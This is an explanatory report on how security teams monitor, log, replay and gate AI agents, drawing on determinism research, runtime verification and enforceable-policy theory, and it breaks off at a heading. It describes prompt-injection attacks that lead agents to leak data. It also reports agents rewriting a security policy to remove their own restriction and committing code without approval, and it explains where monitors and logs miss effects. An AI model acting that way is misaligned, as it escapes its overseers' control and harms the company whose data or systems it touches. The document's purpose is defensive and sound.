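# Deterministic and Statistical Monitoring of AI Agents in Security Operations

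## How security teams watch AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can take actions, such as running commands on a laptop, querying a database, changing a file or sending an email. Companies have adopted these tools quickly. CrowdStrike reported at RSAC 2026, a large annual security conference, that it had counted more than 1,800 distinct AI applications on its customers' machines (VentureBeat, 2026). Many, though not all, of these are agents, and security teams have to monitor them with tools made for watching people and ordinary programs.

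Security teams disagree about how well they can know what an AI agent is doing. Some think fixed rules and complete records can make them certain, while others think only statistical detection can handle behaviour that nobody specified in advance.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request such as "list the files in this folder". The harness carries out each tool call, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back, until the model returns a final answer. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the final answer ("I added the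 file you asked for") may not mention any of them.

Requests and results pass through the harness as text, so it is a natural place to keep a trace, the ordered record of one run. But a trace of tool calls is not a record of effects, meaning the changes and disclosures that actually happen. A single call to run a script can start many programs. Sysdig, which sells monitoring for cloud systems, finds about seven operating-system processes for every action in an agent's own log, according to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (2026). This figure is early data from Sysdig's own product, and the ratio surely varies with the work. The prompt is also a poor archive. When a conversation grows too long for the model, Codex replaces the earlier part with a shorter stand-in.

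Codex has a built-in tool for shell commands and a web search tool that OpenAI runs on its own systems. Users add other tools, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. In MCP's official architecture, a host application (here, the harness) connects to servers, which are programs that each offer some tools, such as "search customer records". A server can run on the same computer as the host or remotely. It is designed to receive only the information it needs for its own job, while the full conversation stays with the host.

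That helps protect privacy but makes investigations harder. The operator of the customer-records server can log a request for 400 records, but not the reason for it or where the records went next. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol also removed sessions, according to its version history, so grouping a server's requests by task now requires an identifier from another source. Codex's sandbox for shell commands does not cover MCP tools, which have to enforce their own limits, as Bolin notes.

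### The security operations centre and its instruments

Elastic Security Labs' *Why 2026 is the Year to Upgrade to an Agentic AI SOC* defines a security operations centre (SOC) as the team that monitors an organisation's systems, detects attacks and responds to them. SOC analysts work from logs and the alerts that software raises on them, and rarely watch anything directly.

The central tool is usually a SIEM (security information and event management). NIST's *Security Information and Event Management (SIEM) Tool* defines it as an application that gathers security data from many components and presents it through one interface. According to Australian-led government guidance, *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a well-configured SIEM also applies rules and filters to the data and compares activity with a baseline of business as usual. Security operations centres therefore used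 fixed rules and statistics in the same tool well before AI agents became a concern. A SIEM's main weakness is that it misses events on systems whose logs it doesn't collect. In the guidance's example, an organisation that collects logs from ten of its twelve directory servers, the machines that manage accounts and logins, cannot see events on the other two.

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) puts a sensor on each laptop or server. The sensor records commands, scripts, file activity, network connections and the process tree, which shows which program started which. Elia Zaitsev, CrowdStrike's chief technology officer, told VentureBeat that in most default logs, a browser controlled by an agent looks exactly like one controlled by its owner. The process tree distinguishes them by showing whether the desktop or an AI application launched the browser. EDR cannot follow data once it leaves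 the machine.

Behaviour analytics, often a feature of the SIEM, models what a user or program normally does and flags deviations. For agents, Microsoft suggests tracking how often they call tools, how much they retrieve and how many tokens (the units of text a model processes) they consume. The method needs a record of past behaviour, and little exists for agents. VentureBeat reviewed the announcements at RSAC 2026 and found no vendor offering a ready-made baseline of agent behaviour, so customers had to build their own and tolerate false alarms while it was new.

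SOCs also use agents in their own work, and the trade press often mixes this subject with the monitoring of agents. Microsoft (2026) lists products to "secure agents" separately from products to "defend using agents and experts". CrowdStrike, for instance, sells agents that sort alerts, hunt for intruders and analyse malware, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike touts agentic SOC to tackle security woes*. These agents hold credentials and take actions, so the SOC has to watch them too.

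### One task across laptop, SaaS and cloud

Agents run in three kinds of place, and what the customer can see differs in each. In the cloud, a company rents computers and storage and configures them itself, including much of the logging. With SaaS (software as a service), the vendor runs the software and the customer sees only the logs the vendor supplies. The edge means the machines outside the data centre where agents run or their traffic passes: laptops, phones, browsers, on-site devices and network gateways. Laptops attracted the least interest of these for years, but TechTarget's *RSAC 2026* (2026) reports that attention is returning to them because the agents that work reliably under real workloads combine local data, scripts and small models.

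An ordinary task crosses all three. A sales assistant agent on an employee's laptop gets a request to summarise the accounts due for renewal and send the summary to a manager. It reads customer records in a SaaS application, writes the summary to cloud storage and emails it. Suppose the agent's tools also run on the laptop and the company has reasonably good logging.

| Step | Harness trace | EDR on the laptop | Log kept by the service |
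|---|---|---|---|
| Employee makes the request | Full text | The assistant's process, but not the text | The AI provider's activity log, if it offers one |
| Assistant reads customer records | Tool call and the records returned | A connection to the SaaS vendor | Account, time and perhaps which records |
| Assistant writes the summary to cloud storage | Tool call and reported result | A connection to the cloud provider, plus any local copy of the file | Identity, file and time, if the company logs writes |
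| Assistant emails the summary | Tool call with recipient and text | A connection to the mail service | Sender, recipient and time |

The SIEM holds whichever of these the company forwards to it, and behaviour analytics uses the same data. If the MCP server for customer records runs remotely, EDR captures less, recording a connection to that server but not the server's communication with the SaaS application.

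Each service's log describes a permitted operation by a valid account. Without the trace, no single column in the table shows whether customer data left the company through an agent, or on whose instruction. The trace, in turn, contains only what the harness reported about events in the storage account and the mail system. IBM says the evidence is usually in different places, and teams that cannot connect it have to reconstruct events by hand after an incident. IBM sells a product for this problem, but the table supports its account. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* cites a survey by the monitoring vendor WanAware that also supports it. Nine in ten IT leaders said they could root out a rogue agent, but only 26% thought they could measure its impact within minutes.

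Suppose an attacker plants a sentence in a customer record that tells the assistant to copy the summary to an outside address. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model does not reliably separate the data it reads from the instructions it should follow. Microsoft describes a similar attack in which a research agent fetches a web page with hidden instructions and passes the content to an email agent, which forwards sensitive documents to the attacker. No component fails, so the usual health measures (errors, delays, downtime) look normal. In the sales example, the only visible difference might be one extra recipient. A rule against outside addresses would catch it if the sales team could work under that restriction, and a statistical detector might catch it if the address were unusual enough.

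### Visibility

"Visibility" is an old term in network security, but its current meaning for AI agents comes from Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), who used it to mean information about who uses agents, where, why and how. Their concerns extended beyond the SOC. They proposed three measures to help regulators and the public trace harm to somebody accountable and notice slow or scattered effects that no single incident would reveal.

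An agent identifier shows that a request comes from an agent, and possibly which one, and can include details about its user, its developer and the company that runs it. In the sales example, an identifier would let the SaaS vendor distinguish the assistant's actions in its log from those of the employee whose account it uses. Real-time monitoring checks activity as it happens, without necessarily storing it. Because these checks must produce immediate results, Chan and colleagues thought real-time monitoring best suited to clear rules, such as limits on tools or caps on usage, though they also allowed for flagging anomalies. Activity logs keep inputs and outputs so that investigators can later work out what an agent did and whose choices led to it.

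Chan and colleagues also noted that how much of an agent's activity can be monitored depends on who is monitoring it. The company that runs an agent can in principle see all its inputs and outputs, while a tool provider sees only the requests to its own tool. Agents that people run on their own hardware may escape company oversight altogether. Chan and colleagues suggested that tool providers could refuse agents without identifiers, but conceded that an agent could avoid this check by using the website as a person would instead of the official interface. They also worried about privacy, because the log of an agent that does much of someone's work is close to being a log of that person. They therefore wanted the amount of recording to rise with the risk of the activity.

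### Certainty or probability

At RSAC 2026, Dean Sysman, co-founder of the security company Axonius, said that security teams have always treated systems as deterministic and people as probabilistic, ITPro reported in *Systems are deterministic, people are probabilistic*. Teams can forecast what a computer will do and plan a response, but Sysman said of people, "Nobody ever knows what somebody is going to do". AI behaves in both ways, so a team cannot simply assign agents to the staff who handle systems or the staff who handle people. Sysman added that seeing what agents do is not enough unless someone owns the risk and acts on it.

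Zaitsev argues that security teams should record what an agent does instead of guessing its intent. "Observing actual kinetic actions is a structured, solvable problem," Zaitsev told VentureBeat. "Intent is not." CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, described two cases from Fortune 50 companies. In one, a chief executive's agent lacked the permissions to fix a problem, so it rewrote the company's security policy to remove the restriction, and every identity check passed. In the other, 100 agents on Slack passed a code fix among themselves until one of them committed it without human approval. Both companies found out by accident.

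Others on this side favour blocking. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises designers to rely more on deterministic safeguards that constrain a system's actions without using a language model, but warns that some risk of prompt injection will remain. Madhu Shashanka, chief scientist at Concentric AI, argues in Help Net Security's *LLM agent security needs more than guardrails* (2026) that controls on a model's behaviour never fully eliminate bad outcomes, whereas an agent cannot leak a file it cannot read. In Global Security Mag's *Pacing AI innovation?*, Eric Capuano, who directs SOC operations at Black Hills Information Security, asks for narrow permissions and no outbound connections by default, but also wants every action logged "as an action, not buried in a chat transcript".

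Microsoft takes the opposite approach. It argues that AI systems are probabilistic by design, so nobody can list their failures in advance, and teams should learn what normal activity looks like and raise an alert on meaningful departures. Kamal Hathi, general manager of the SIEM maker Splunk, says in Asharq Al-Awsat's *تحدي الذكاء الاصطناعي المقبل هو معرفة ما يفعله الوكيل ولماذا* that using one large model to judge another is slow and expensive, so some systems check only 10 or 20 percent of an agent's actions. Splunk uses a smaller model to score nearly all of them, though the scores can still be wrong.

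Nearly everyone in this debate sells what they recommend, and the two sides differ less than their slogans suggest. Zaitsev's method is partly statistical, since it compares each recorded action with a behavioural baseline. It needs the baseline because a record that an agent changed a policy file does not show that the change was wrong, and VentureBeat found that CrowdStrike shipped no dedicated rule for that case. Microsoft's baselines are only as good as the logs they are built on, and it asks for very full logs, covering prompts, responses, tools, arguments and permissions. Both sides therefore need the record, but they disagree about what a security team may conclude from it. The argument is harder to follow because they use "deterministic" in different senses. Sysman uses it to describe a machine whose behaviour people can forecast, while the NCSC uses it for a safeguard with no language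 model inside.

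## Four things "deterministic" can mean

Someone who calls the monitoring of an AI agent "deterministic" could be making any of four claims:

1. Repeatability: the agent does the same thing every time it gets the same input.
2. Completeness: the log contains every effect of a stated kind, such as every email that leaves a company account.
3. Consistency: a rule gives the same verdict every time it runs on the same record.
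4. Prevention: a forbidden effect cannot happen.

ITPro reported from RSAC that Dean Sysman said security teams can forecast what systems do, which is a point about repeatability. Elia Zaitsev's advice to record what agents do relies on completeness. The NCSC's deterministic safeguards offer consistency, and they also offer prevention when they block an action outright.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. In each of the following situations, one claim holds and another fails.

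| Situation | Holds | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| An agent gives identical output for identical prompts, but nobody turned on logging | Repeatability | Completeness |
| An agent behaves differently on every run, and a recorder captures every effect | Completeness | Repeatability |
| A language model reviews a complete log and reaches different verdicts on different days | Completeness | Consistency |
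| An exact rule runs on a log with gaps | Consistency | Completeness |
| An exact rule checks a complete log once a night, hours after any leak | Consistency | Prevention |
| An agent runs on a machine with no network connection and no logs, so it cannot upload anything | Prevention | Completeness |

### Why identical prompts give different answers

A language model assigns a score, called a logit, to every token that could come next. The serving software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the token with the highest score, so identical prompts should produce identical text, but often the text differs.

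In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses had the same first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

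Part of the cause is that computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab ran the same matrix multiplication on the same data 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time. The lab showed that the common explanation, that a GPU's many cores finish and therefore add up their results in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for language models. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a paper on AI-written GPU code, also treats this kind of variation as uncommon when models generate text.

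Other people's requests change the order of addition. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and its GPU programs, called kernels, divide up long sums differently depending on the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digits can change which one the model picks, and the model then generates the rest of its output from different text.

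A one-word difference in an agent's output can lead to a different action. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared repeated runs of a coding agent and found that they first differed at a median of token 5 at temperature 1.0, and only as late as token 56 at temperature zero. In one pair, the runs diverged at token 94, where one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". They then made different first tool calls, and only one solved the task.

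Batch-invariant inference removes this source of variation by using kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. They are slower, however. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some optimisation. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models, now offer batch-invariant modes. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needs determinism can cut a server's throughput by 56%, because every other request in the batch has to use the slower kernels too. *CoRun* (2026) tries to avoid this slowdown by keeping mostly ordinary kernels and padding the batches to keep their shape the same.

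Besides varying the batch size, a server may process a long prompt in pieces of different sizes or reuse stored calculations from an earlier request. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, therefore define determinism for the whole serving system. If the model, configuration, prompt and initial state of the sampler are fixed, any two executions must produce bit-for-bit identical logits at every output position that both reach. They tested the existing deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang. On a Llama model, vLLM's mode matched in every comparison, but one of two SGLang configurations matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between processing a text as a prompt and generating it token by token. On a Gemma model, every configuration of both programs had mismatches in every category of test. Their own system, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models and has a machine-checked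 proof, but it runs more slowly than the default modes of vLLM and SGLang.

So a company that runs its own model can have repeatability if it is willing to pay for it, while a customer of a hosted model depends on the provider to offer it.

Repeatability is less useful to a security team than it may sound. It is guaranteed only for identical prompts, and an agent's prompts include tool results that change from day to day. Qin and colleagues also point out that a deterministic system can still produce wrong output. If a sentence planted in a customer record causes a repeatable agent to leak a file, the agent will leak the file every time it receives the same prompt.

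Whether an agent counts as deterministic also depends on which behaviour is compared. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) examined runs of several models on synthetic financial tasks. On data-handling problems, Claude Sonnet 4 at its provider's default settings reached the same decision in all three trials on 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, a record with a negative trade price, all three runs ended in the decision "quarantine", but only one called the tool that escalates the problem to a human. Comparing only the final decisions would have missed this difference. Running too few trials can also hide variation. Khatchadourian calculates that an agent that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time will give the same answer throughout 73% of three-run tests, but only about 43% of eight-run tests.

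### Replaying a run

After an incident, investigators want to see the run again. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder for agents and warns that rerunning an agent amounts to a new experiment. The provider may have since changed the model, and the files and web pages the agent read may have changed too.

Replay from a record avoids this. The harness runs as before, but whenever it would call the model or a tool, the replay software returns the stored result. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores each model response under a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entire request, so the same request gets the same response during replay. In strict mode, the software also compares the new sequence of events with the old one and stops at the first difference.

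None of this requires a deterministic model. *Repair or Resample* (2026) sets out four conditions for a faithful replay:

- The task, starting state, code and configuration are the same.
- The agent software's own steps are deterministic, given the same inputs.
- The recording contains every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run.
- The replay software checks that each request matches the recorded one before it returns the recorded answer.

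Replay can also test a repair. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) does this with six small recorded failures. In one, a tool misread a request to trade about $1,000 of stock as an order to sell 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The test feeds the recorded model output to a new version of the tool and checks whether that version blocks the order. In all six cases, the test failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code. Full replay from the record made no model calls and gave identical results in all 20 runs. The benchmark used simulated models, so it tested the replay mechanism but not how well recording works with a live provider.

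The third condition is the weak point. In Chronicle, developers mark the calls that the software should record, and an unmarked call runs live. A recorded tool call contains only the tool's input and output, so if a script opened a network connection that nobody recorded, the replay will leave it out. An investigator therefore needs some other reason to believe that the record is complete.

### What a complete record requires

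Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI Agent*, observes that security teams can state what an agent may do and asks whether they can prove what it did. Teams can prove this for a given kind of effect if every path to that effect passes through the recorder and the recorder stores the event before the effect becomes final. A detailed log of the sales assistant's email tool fails this condition if the assistant can also send messages through webmail in a browser.

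Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, turn this condition into a theorem. In their design, the agent only proposes actions. A gateway allows or refuses each one under a "contract" that states what the run may do, a component called the effector carries out the permitted actions, and a recorder signs and stores the events. The design aims at five guarantees:

- Authorisation: no effect happens without valid permission under the contract.
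- Path compliance: every effect stays within the scope that the gateway approved.
- Null effect on deny: an action that the gateway refuses leaves no lasting change.
- History integrity: the trace is an unaltered record of what happened.
- Replayability: replaying the trace with its saved context gives the same final result and the same changes.

A program called the validator can check signatures, permissions and the order of events in a trace. But the guarantees concern what happened, and a trace could pass every check and still omit an effect. Rhodes and Kang therefore need completeness, which means that for every lasting change m inside a declared boundary, the trace contains an event e that describes m, and the recorder sealed e before m took place (Seal(e) < Commit(m)).

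The lemma derives this from four conditions: only the effector's credentials can make changes inside the boundary, the effector must send each event to the recorder, it must wait for a signed receipt before making the change, and nobody has compromised the recorder's signing key. Every change therefore has to go through the effector, which cannot proceed without a receipt that nobody can forge.

The lemma is useful because it turns the vague question of whether everything was logged into one that security teams already know how to investigate, which is whether anything except the effector can make the change. It also requires no assumption about the agent, so the record will be complete even if the model is erratic or under an attacker's control. The log may contain too much, since a crash between the receipt and the change would leave an event for a change that never happened. For an investigator,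 that is a much smaller problem than a change missing from the log.

The lemma fails if a credential leaks. A developer who puts a database password in a script on the agent's machine has created a second path to the database, and the recorder knows nothing about it. Rhodes and Kang include this possibility in their main theorem. Leaving aside the tiny chance that someone breaks the cryptography, the probability that an attacker gets a valid-looking trace past the validator while violating one of the guarantees is at most

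ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

Here ε_tc is the probability that an effect inside the boundary is missing from the trace, ε_dep is the probability that a step used an undeclared input, and ε_clock is the probability that the recorder's clock ran out of order. Rhodes and Kang give no values for these, because they depend on how well a company manages its credentials and systems. The guarantee is proved in theory, but in any real deployment it holds only with some probability.

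Their experiments do not show how large that probability is. They ran 10,000 trials of each kind of attack, altering traces and injecting writes that skipped the gateway, and the validator rejected every one. They acknowledge that this follows from the construction. The illicit writes in these tests were in the trace but lacked an approval. A write made with a stolen password would not have been in the trace, so the validator could not have rejected it.

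Completeness also reduces availability. The prototype added only about 2.7 milliseconds per run, but an effector that must wait for a receipt has to stop working when the recorder fails. Seyedkazemi Ardebili made the opposite choice for NovaFabric, whose capture layers fail open by default. If something goes wrong inside the recorder, the software logs the error and the agent carries on. That is sensible for a developer debugging an agent, but it means an investigator can treat an event's absence from the record only as weak evidence that it did not happen.

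### Consistent rules and prevented effects

Consistency is the easiest of the four claims to satisfy. Any ordinary program without random choices or hidden inputs gives the same verdict on the same record. So do most statistical detectors, as long as nobody retrains them or changes the alarm threshold between runs. A detector can therefore be both deterministic and statistical, which makes the choice between the two slightly misleading. A language model that judges records is less certain to be consistent, because batching can also change its answers.

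A rule can return the same verdict on every run and still be wrong. For example, a rule might raise an alert when an agent reads customer records and then emails an outside address. If the mail log is missing the hour when the agent sent the email, the rule will find no violation however often an analyst reruns it, and the analyst may mistake the repeated result for confirmation.

Computer scientists who study monitoring deal with this by allowing a third verdict. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, defines a monitor that answers "true" if a property holds in every run that fits the observations, "false" if it holds in none of them, and "?" otherwise. For the missing hour, the right answer to "did the agent obey the rule?" is "?". A monitoring rule that can only raise an alert or stay silent has to represent "?" as silence. However, a monitor can return "?" only if it can detect that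 data might be missing.

Prevention differs in that it acts before the effect. If the sales assistant cannot reach outside addresses, it cannot send a summary to one, whether or not anyone can predict its behaviour or read its logs. Where the assistant needs some access, a gate can check each action before it takes effect. Neither measure ensures that the permitted actions are good. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that a contract which authorises harmful actions will produce a harmful run that passes every check.

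A similar caution applies to an argument popular among software engineers, that a result has to be exact but the means of reaching it need not be deterministic. Steven Sklar makes this argument in *Non-Determinism Doesn't Matter* (sklar.rocks, 2026) and recommends that agents call tested tools that behave the same way every time. This is good advice for building the tools, but even a reliable refund tool will refund the wrong customer if the agent gives it the wrong name.

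### When two runs leave the same log

Suppose the sales assistant runs twice. The company logs when it reads records, writes files or sends email, but not when it uploads to websites.

| | What happened | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Run A | read, write, email | read, write, email |
| Run B | read, write, upload to an outside site, email | read, write, email |

Runs A and B have identical logs, but only run B leaks customer data. A detector computes its verdict from the log, which here means everything the detector receives, so it cannot distinguish the two runs. A rule must flag both or neither, a statistical model must give both the same score, and a detector that makes random choices must flag each with the same probability. Among runs that leave this log, any detector's recall therefore equals its false-positive rate.

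If past investigations found that one in 1,000 runs with this log included an upload, 0.1% is a reasonable estimate of the probability that the next such run will include one. That estimate may help a manager decide whether better logging is worth the money, but it does not help an analyst determine whether run A or run B leaked the data.

Engineers worked out the general form of this limit for faults in industrial systems. Sampath and colleagues defined it in 1995, in *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems*; a discrete-event system is one whose behaviour consists of separate events, as an agent's does. Let L be the set of all runs that the system can produce. Let P(w) be the log that a run w leaves, which is the run minus its unlogged events. The system is diagnosable for a violation f if there is a number n such that:

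- for every run s in L that ends with f, and every continuation t of at least n events,
- every run w in L with P(w) = P(st) also contains f.

In other words, within n events of a violation, the log no longer matches any run without one. *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (2010) gives an equivalent test that is easier to use. A system is not diagnosable exactly when, for every delay, some run that continues at least that long after a violation leaves the same log as some run without one. The sales assistant is not diagnosable if it can continue ordinary work indefinitely after the upload, because its log then stays identical to that of a run without a violation.

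Bollig gives small examples of other systems in which waiting does help. In one, a visible event always occurs two steps after the hidden error, as if the outside website sent a receipt to the company's mailbox after each upload, so the observer learns of the error a little late. In another, the error leaves a blank where a normal event should be, and an observer who counts the steps will notice. Numbered log entries work similarly, since a missing number shows that an entry is gone. In a further example, a visible sign always appears eventually but can take any length of time. Bollig counts that system as diagnosable, but it fails the 1995 definition, which requires a fixed n. A security team would probably prefer the older definition, because an alert with no deadline could arrive long after the data has gone.

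Real logs also lose events at random. *A Uniform Framework for Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems with Unreliable Sensors* (2022) handles this by treating each combination of events and possible observations as a separate run. If a sensor might miss an upload, then a run with a missed upload belongs to L, and it may have the same log as an innocent run. If the company starts logging uploads but the sensor misses one in ten, an exact rule can catch 90% of runs with a single upload. To catch any of the rest, it would have to flag every run with the log "read, write, email", including the innocent ones.

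Better rules and bigger models do not change this. The company has to change either P or L. It can change P by logging uploads reliably, so that runs A and B leave different logs. Or it can change L by blocking uploads, so that run B cannot happen and the old log is good enough for this purpose. Here a block makes an incomplete log more informative, although blocking and recording are often presented as rival approaches.

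A complete record of effects does not remove every matching pair. For example, the chief executive's agent rewrote a security policy without approval. If the executive had approved the change over the phone, the log of effects would have been the same. The change was a violation because it lacked approval, so no detector can find it unless the log also contains approvals.

A company cannot calculate whether a language-model agent with shell access is diagnosable, because it has no full list of the runs the agent could produce. It can still apply the two-run test by hand. For each effect the company wants to detect, someone can try to construct an innocent run that leaves the same log as a run with that effect. If they succeed, no alert based on that log can settle whether the effect occurred. If they fail, they may have missed such a run, and an attacker who knows what the company logs has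 good reason to search harder for one.

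## Which policies a gate can guarantee

A gate checks each of an agent's actions before it takes effect. It can guarantee that even an unpredictable agent follows a rule, but only for certain kinds of rules and only if engineers build the gate in a certain way.

### The reference monitor

In computer security, a gate is called a reference monitor. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described the idea for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The defences of the time kept outsiders away from the machine but did little against a legitimate user who wrote a hostile program. A company faces a similar problem when its agent holds valid credentials and has read an attacker's instructions.

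Anderson's solution was to check every attempt by a program to use other programs, data or devices against a list of what its user may do. The list can take the form of a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations in each cell. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

- It must always be invoked. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and need the same scrutiny.
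- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system of the period. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program called the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the supervisor is counted as the checking mechanism, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Several teams had also broken into the system, so it was not tamper-proof.

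Anderson put little faith in such break-in exercises as a test, because they can reveal a flaw but leave the system's security unknown when the team fails to get in. This is why the third requirement matters, and why testing a gate with a few hundred attacks cannot replace reading its code.

An agent's gate naturally belongs between the model's tool call and its execution. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the monitor holds the tool call, works out what state it would lead to, and either lets it run or discards it and gives the agent an explanation.

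All three requirements are easy to break in this setting. A gate on Codex's shell commands is not always invoked if the agent can get the same effect through an MCP tool. The second requirement fails when the agent can change the rules, as the chief executive's agent did when it rewrote its company's security policy. A language model that reviews tool calls fails the third requirement because nobody can check its behaviour on every possible text, while a short program that looks up a recipient in a list can meet it.

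Anderson's concept also relies on working hardware, protected communications and reliable identification of users, among other things. Identification is a problem with agents, because a gate at the SaaS vendor cannot apply a rule meant only for agents when an agent uses an employee's account.

### Safety policies and bad prefixes

Even a perfectly built gate cannot enforce every policy. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop it when the next step would break the policy, and proves that they can enforce only safety policies.

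Let P be the set of runs that a policy allows. A prefix is the part of a run that has happened so far, and it is bad if nothing that happens afterwards can bring the run back into P. P is a safety policy if every forbidden run has a bad prefix. In symbols, for every run x that is not in P:

there is an n such that, for every continuation y, x₁x₂…xₙy is not in P.

Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The run "read, send" is a bad prefix, because nothing the program does later can undo the violation. A monitor for this rule needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", moves to "file read" at the first read, and then blocks every send.

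The restriction to safety policies arises because a monitor must decide whether to stop a run before the run is complete. Suppose a run breaks the policy but has no bad prefix, so that at every step it could still turn out to be acceptable. If the monitor stops it, the monitor will also stop some acceptable run that began the same way. If the monitor instead waits until a violation is certain, it will never stop the run.

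"Nobody is denied the database forever" is a rule of this kind, since access might always come later. Adding a deadline, such as 60 seconds, makes it a safety policy, because after 60 seconds the violation is final. A monitor still cannot enforce it, because time keeps passing even if the monitor stops the program. Schneider notes that a limit on the number of execution steps would work, because the monitor can prevent further steps. Basin (2012) later added this distinction to the theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

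A monitor can enforce only safety policies, but not all of them. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) corrected the original account by showing that its formal class of enforceable policies included some that no monitor can enforce.

Schneider makes two more observations that are useful for writing rules. Monitors for different safety policies can run side by side and together enforce all of them. A monitor that enforces a stricter policy also enforces every weaker one that follows from it, so a monitor that stops everything enforces every safety policy, but stricter monitors also stop some harmless runs.

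Like a complete record, the two-state monitor works only if "send" covers every way of sending. Schneider warns that some of these ways may be deep inside the system.

### Judging a program before it runs

The alternative to monitoring a program as it runs is to inspect it beforehand and reject it if it could misbehave. No procedure can do this correctly for every program.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever upload the customer file. If one could, it could also tell whether any program Q will finish. For any Q, someone could write a new program that first runs Q in isolation, so that Q cannot upload anything itself, and then uploads the file. The new program uploads the file exactly when Q finishes, so checking it for uploads would show whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do that for all programs. The same argument works for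 nearly any question about what programs will do.

Inspection is still useful, because a cautious checker can reject every program it cannot prove harmless, although it will also reject some harmless ones. Inspection can give exact answers only for what Hamlen and colleagues call decidable properties, those for which some procedure always finishes with the correct yes or no.

A gate avoids the obstacle because it doesn't have to determine what the program will do in general. Hamlen and colleagues use the example of a rule that no program may write to the first 512 cells of a disk, where the machine keeps its start-up code. It is undecidable whether an arbitrary program will ever do so, but a gate can check a finite list of events to determine whether the run so far contains such a write, or would contain one after the next step. The drawback is that the gate detects the problem late, perhaps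 halfway through a task that it then has to interrupt.

The advantage disappears if the gate checks steps that are too large. When an agent requests to send an email to a stated address, the effect is clear from the request. When it requests to run a script that it has just written, the request is itself an arbitrary program, and determining from the text whether the script is harmless raises Turing's problem again. The gate can instead refuse the script, or let it start and pass each file access and network connection through another gate in the operating system.

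### Three rules for an email and payments assistant

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, brings this theory to agents. Agents strain the older theory in several ways: their effects are often irreversible, their actions carry data such as names and amounts, untrusted text can steer them, and some of their rules depend on meaning. Ray works with an assistant that can send email and transfer money, under three policies:

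- P1: never email text containing personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
- P2: never let the day's transfers to any one recipient exceed a cap.
- P3: after the user revokes access, send nothing further.

P3 needs a single flag. The gate sets it when the user revokes access, and refuses every attempt to send from then on.

P2 needs arithmetic. The gate keeps a counter for each pair of recipient k and day w, starting at zero. When the assistant proposes a transfer of amount v, the gate tests whether

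spent(k, w) + v ≤ c

where c is the cap. If so, it allows the transfer and adds v to the counter. If not, it blocks the transfer and leaves the counter alone. With a cap of $1,000, a sequence of proposals might go like this:

| Proposed transfer | Counter before | Total if allowed | Decision | Counter after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, $400 to Ana | 0 | 400 | Allow | 400 |
| Monday, $500 to Ana | 400 | 900 | Allow | 900 |
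| Monday, $200 to Ana | 900 | 1,100 | Block | 900 |
| Monday, $800 to Ben | 0 | 800 | Allow | 800 |
| Monday, $100 to Ana | 900 | 1,000 | Allow | 1,000 |
| Tuesday, $200 to Ana | 0 | 200 | Allow | 200 |

Tuesday's transfers use a new pair, and therefore a new counter, so nobody has to reset the counters at midnight. The date has to come from a clock the agent cannot influence, because an agent that could fill in the date could start a new counter at any time.

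The gate guarantees exactly what P2 states, which may be less than the company intended. An assistant that sends $1,000 to each of 50 recipients on the same day complies with P2. Preventing this requires another rule, with one counter for the day's total.

### Ray's Theorem 1

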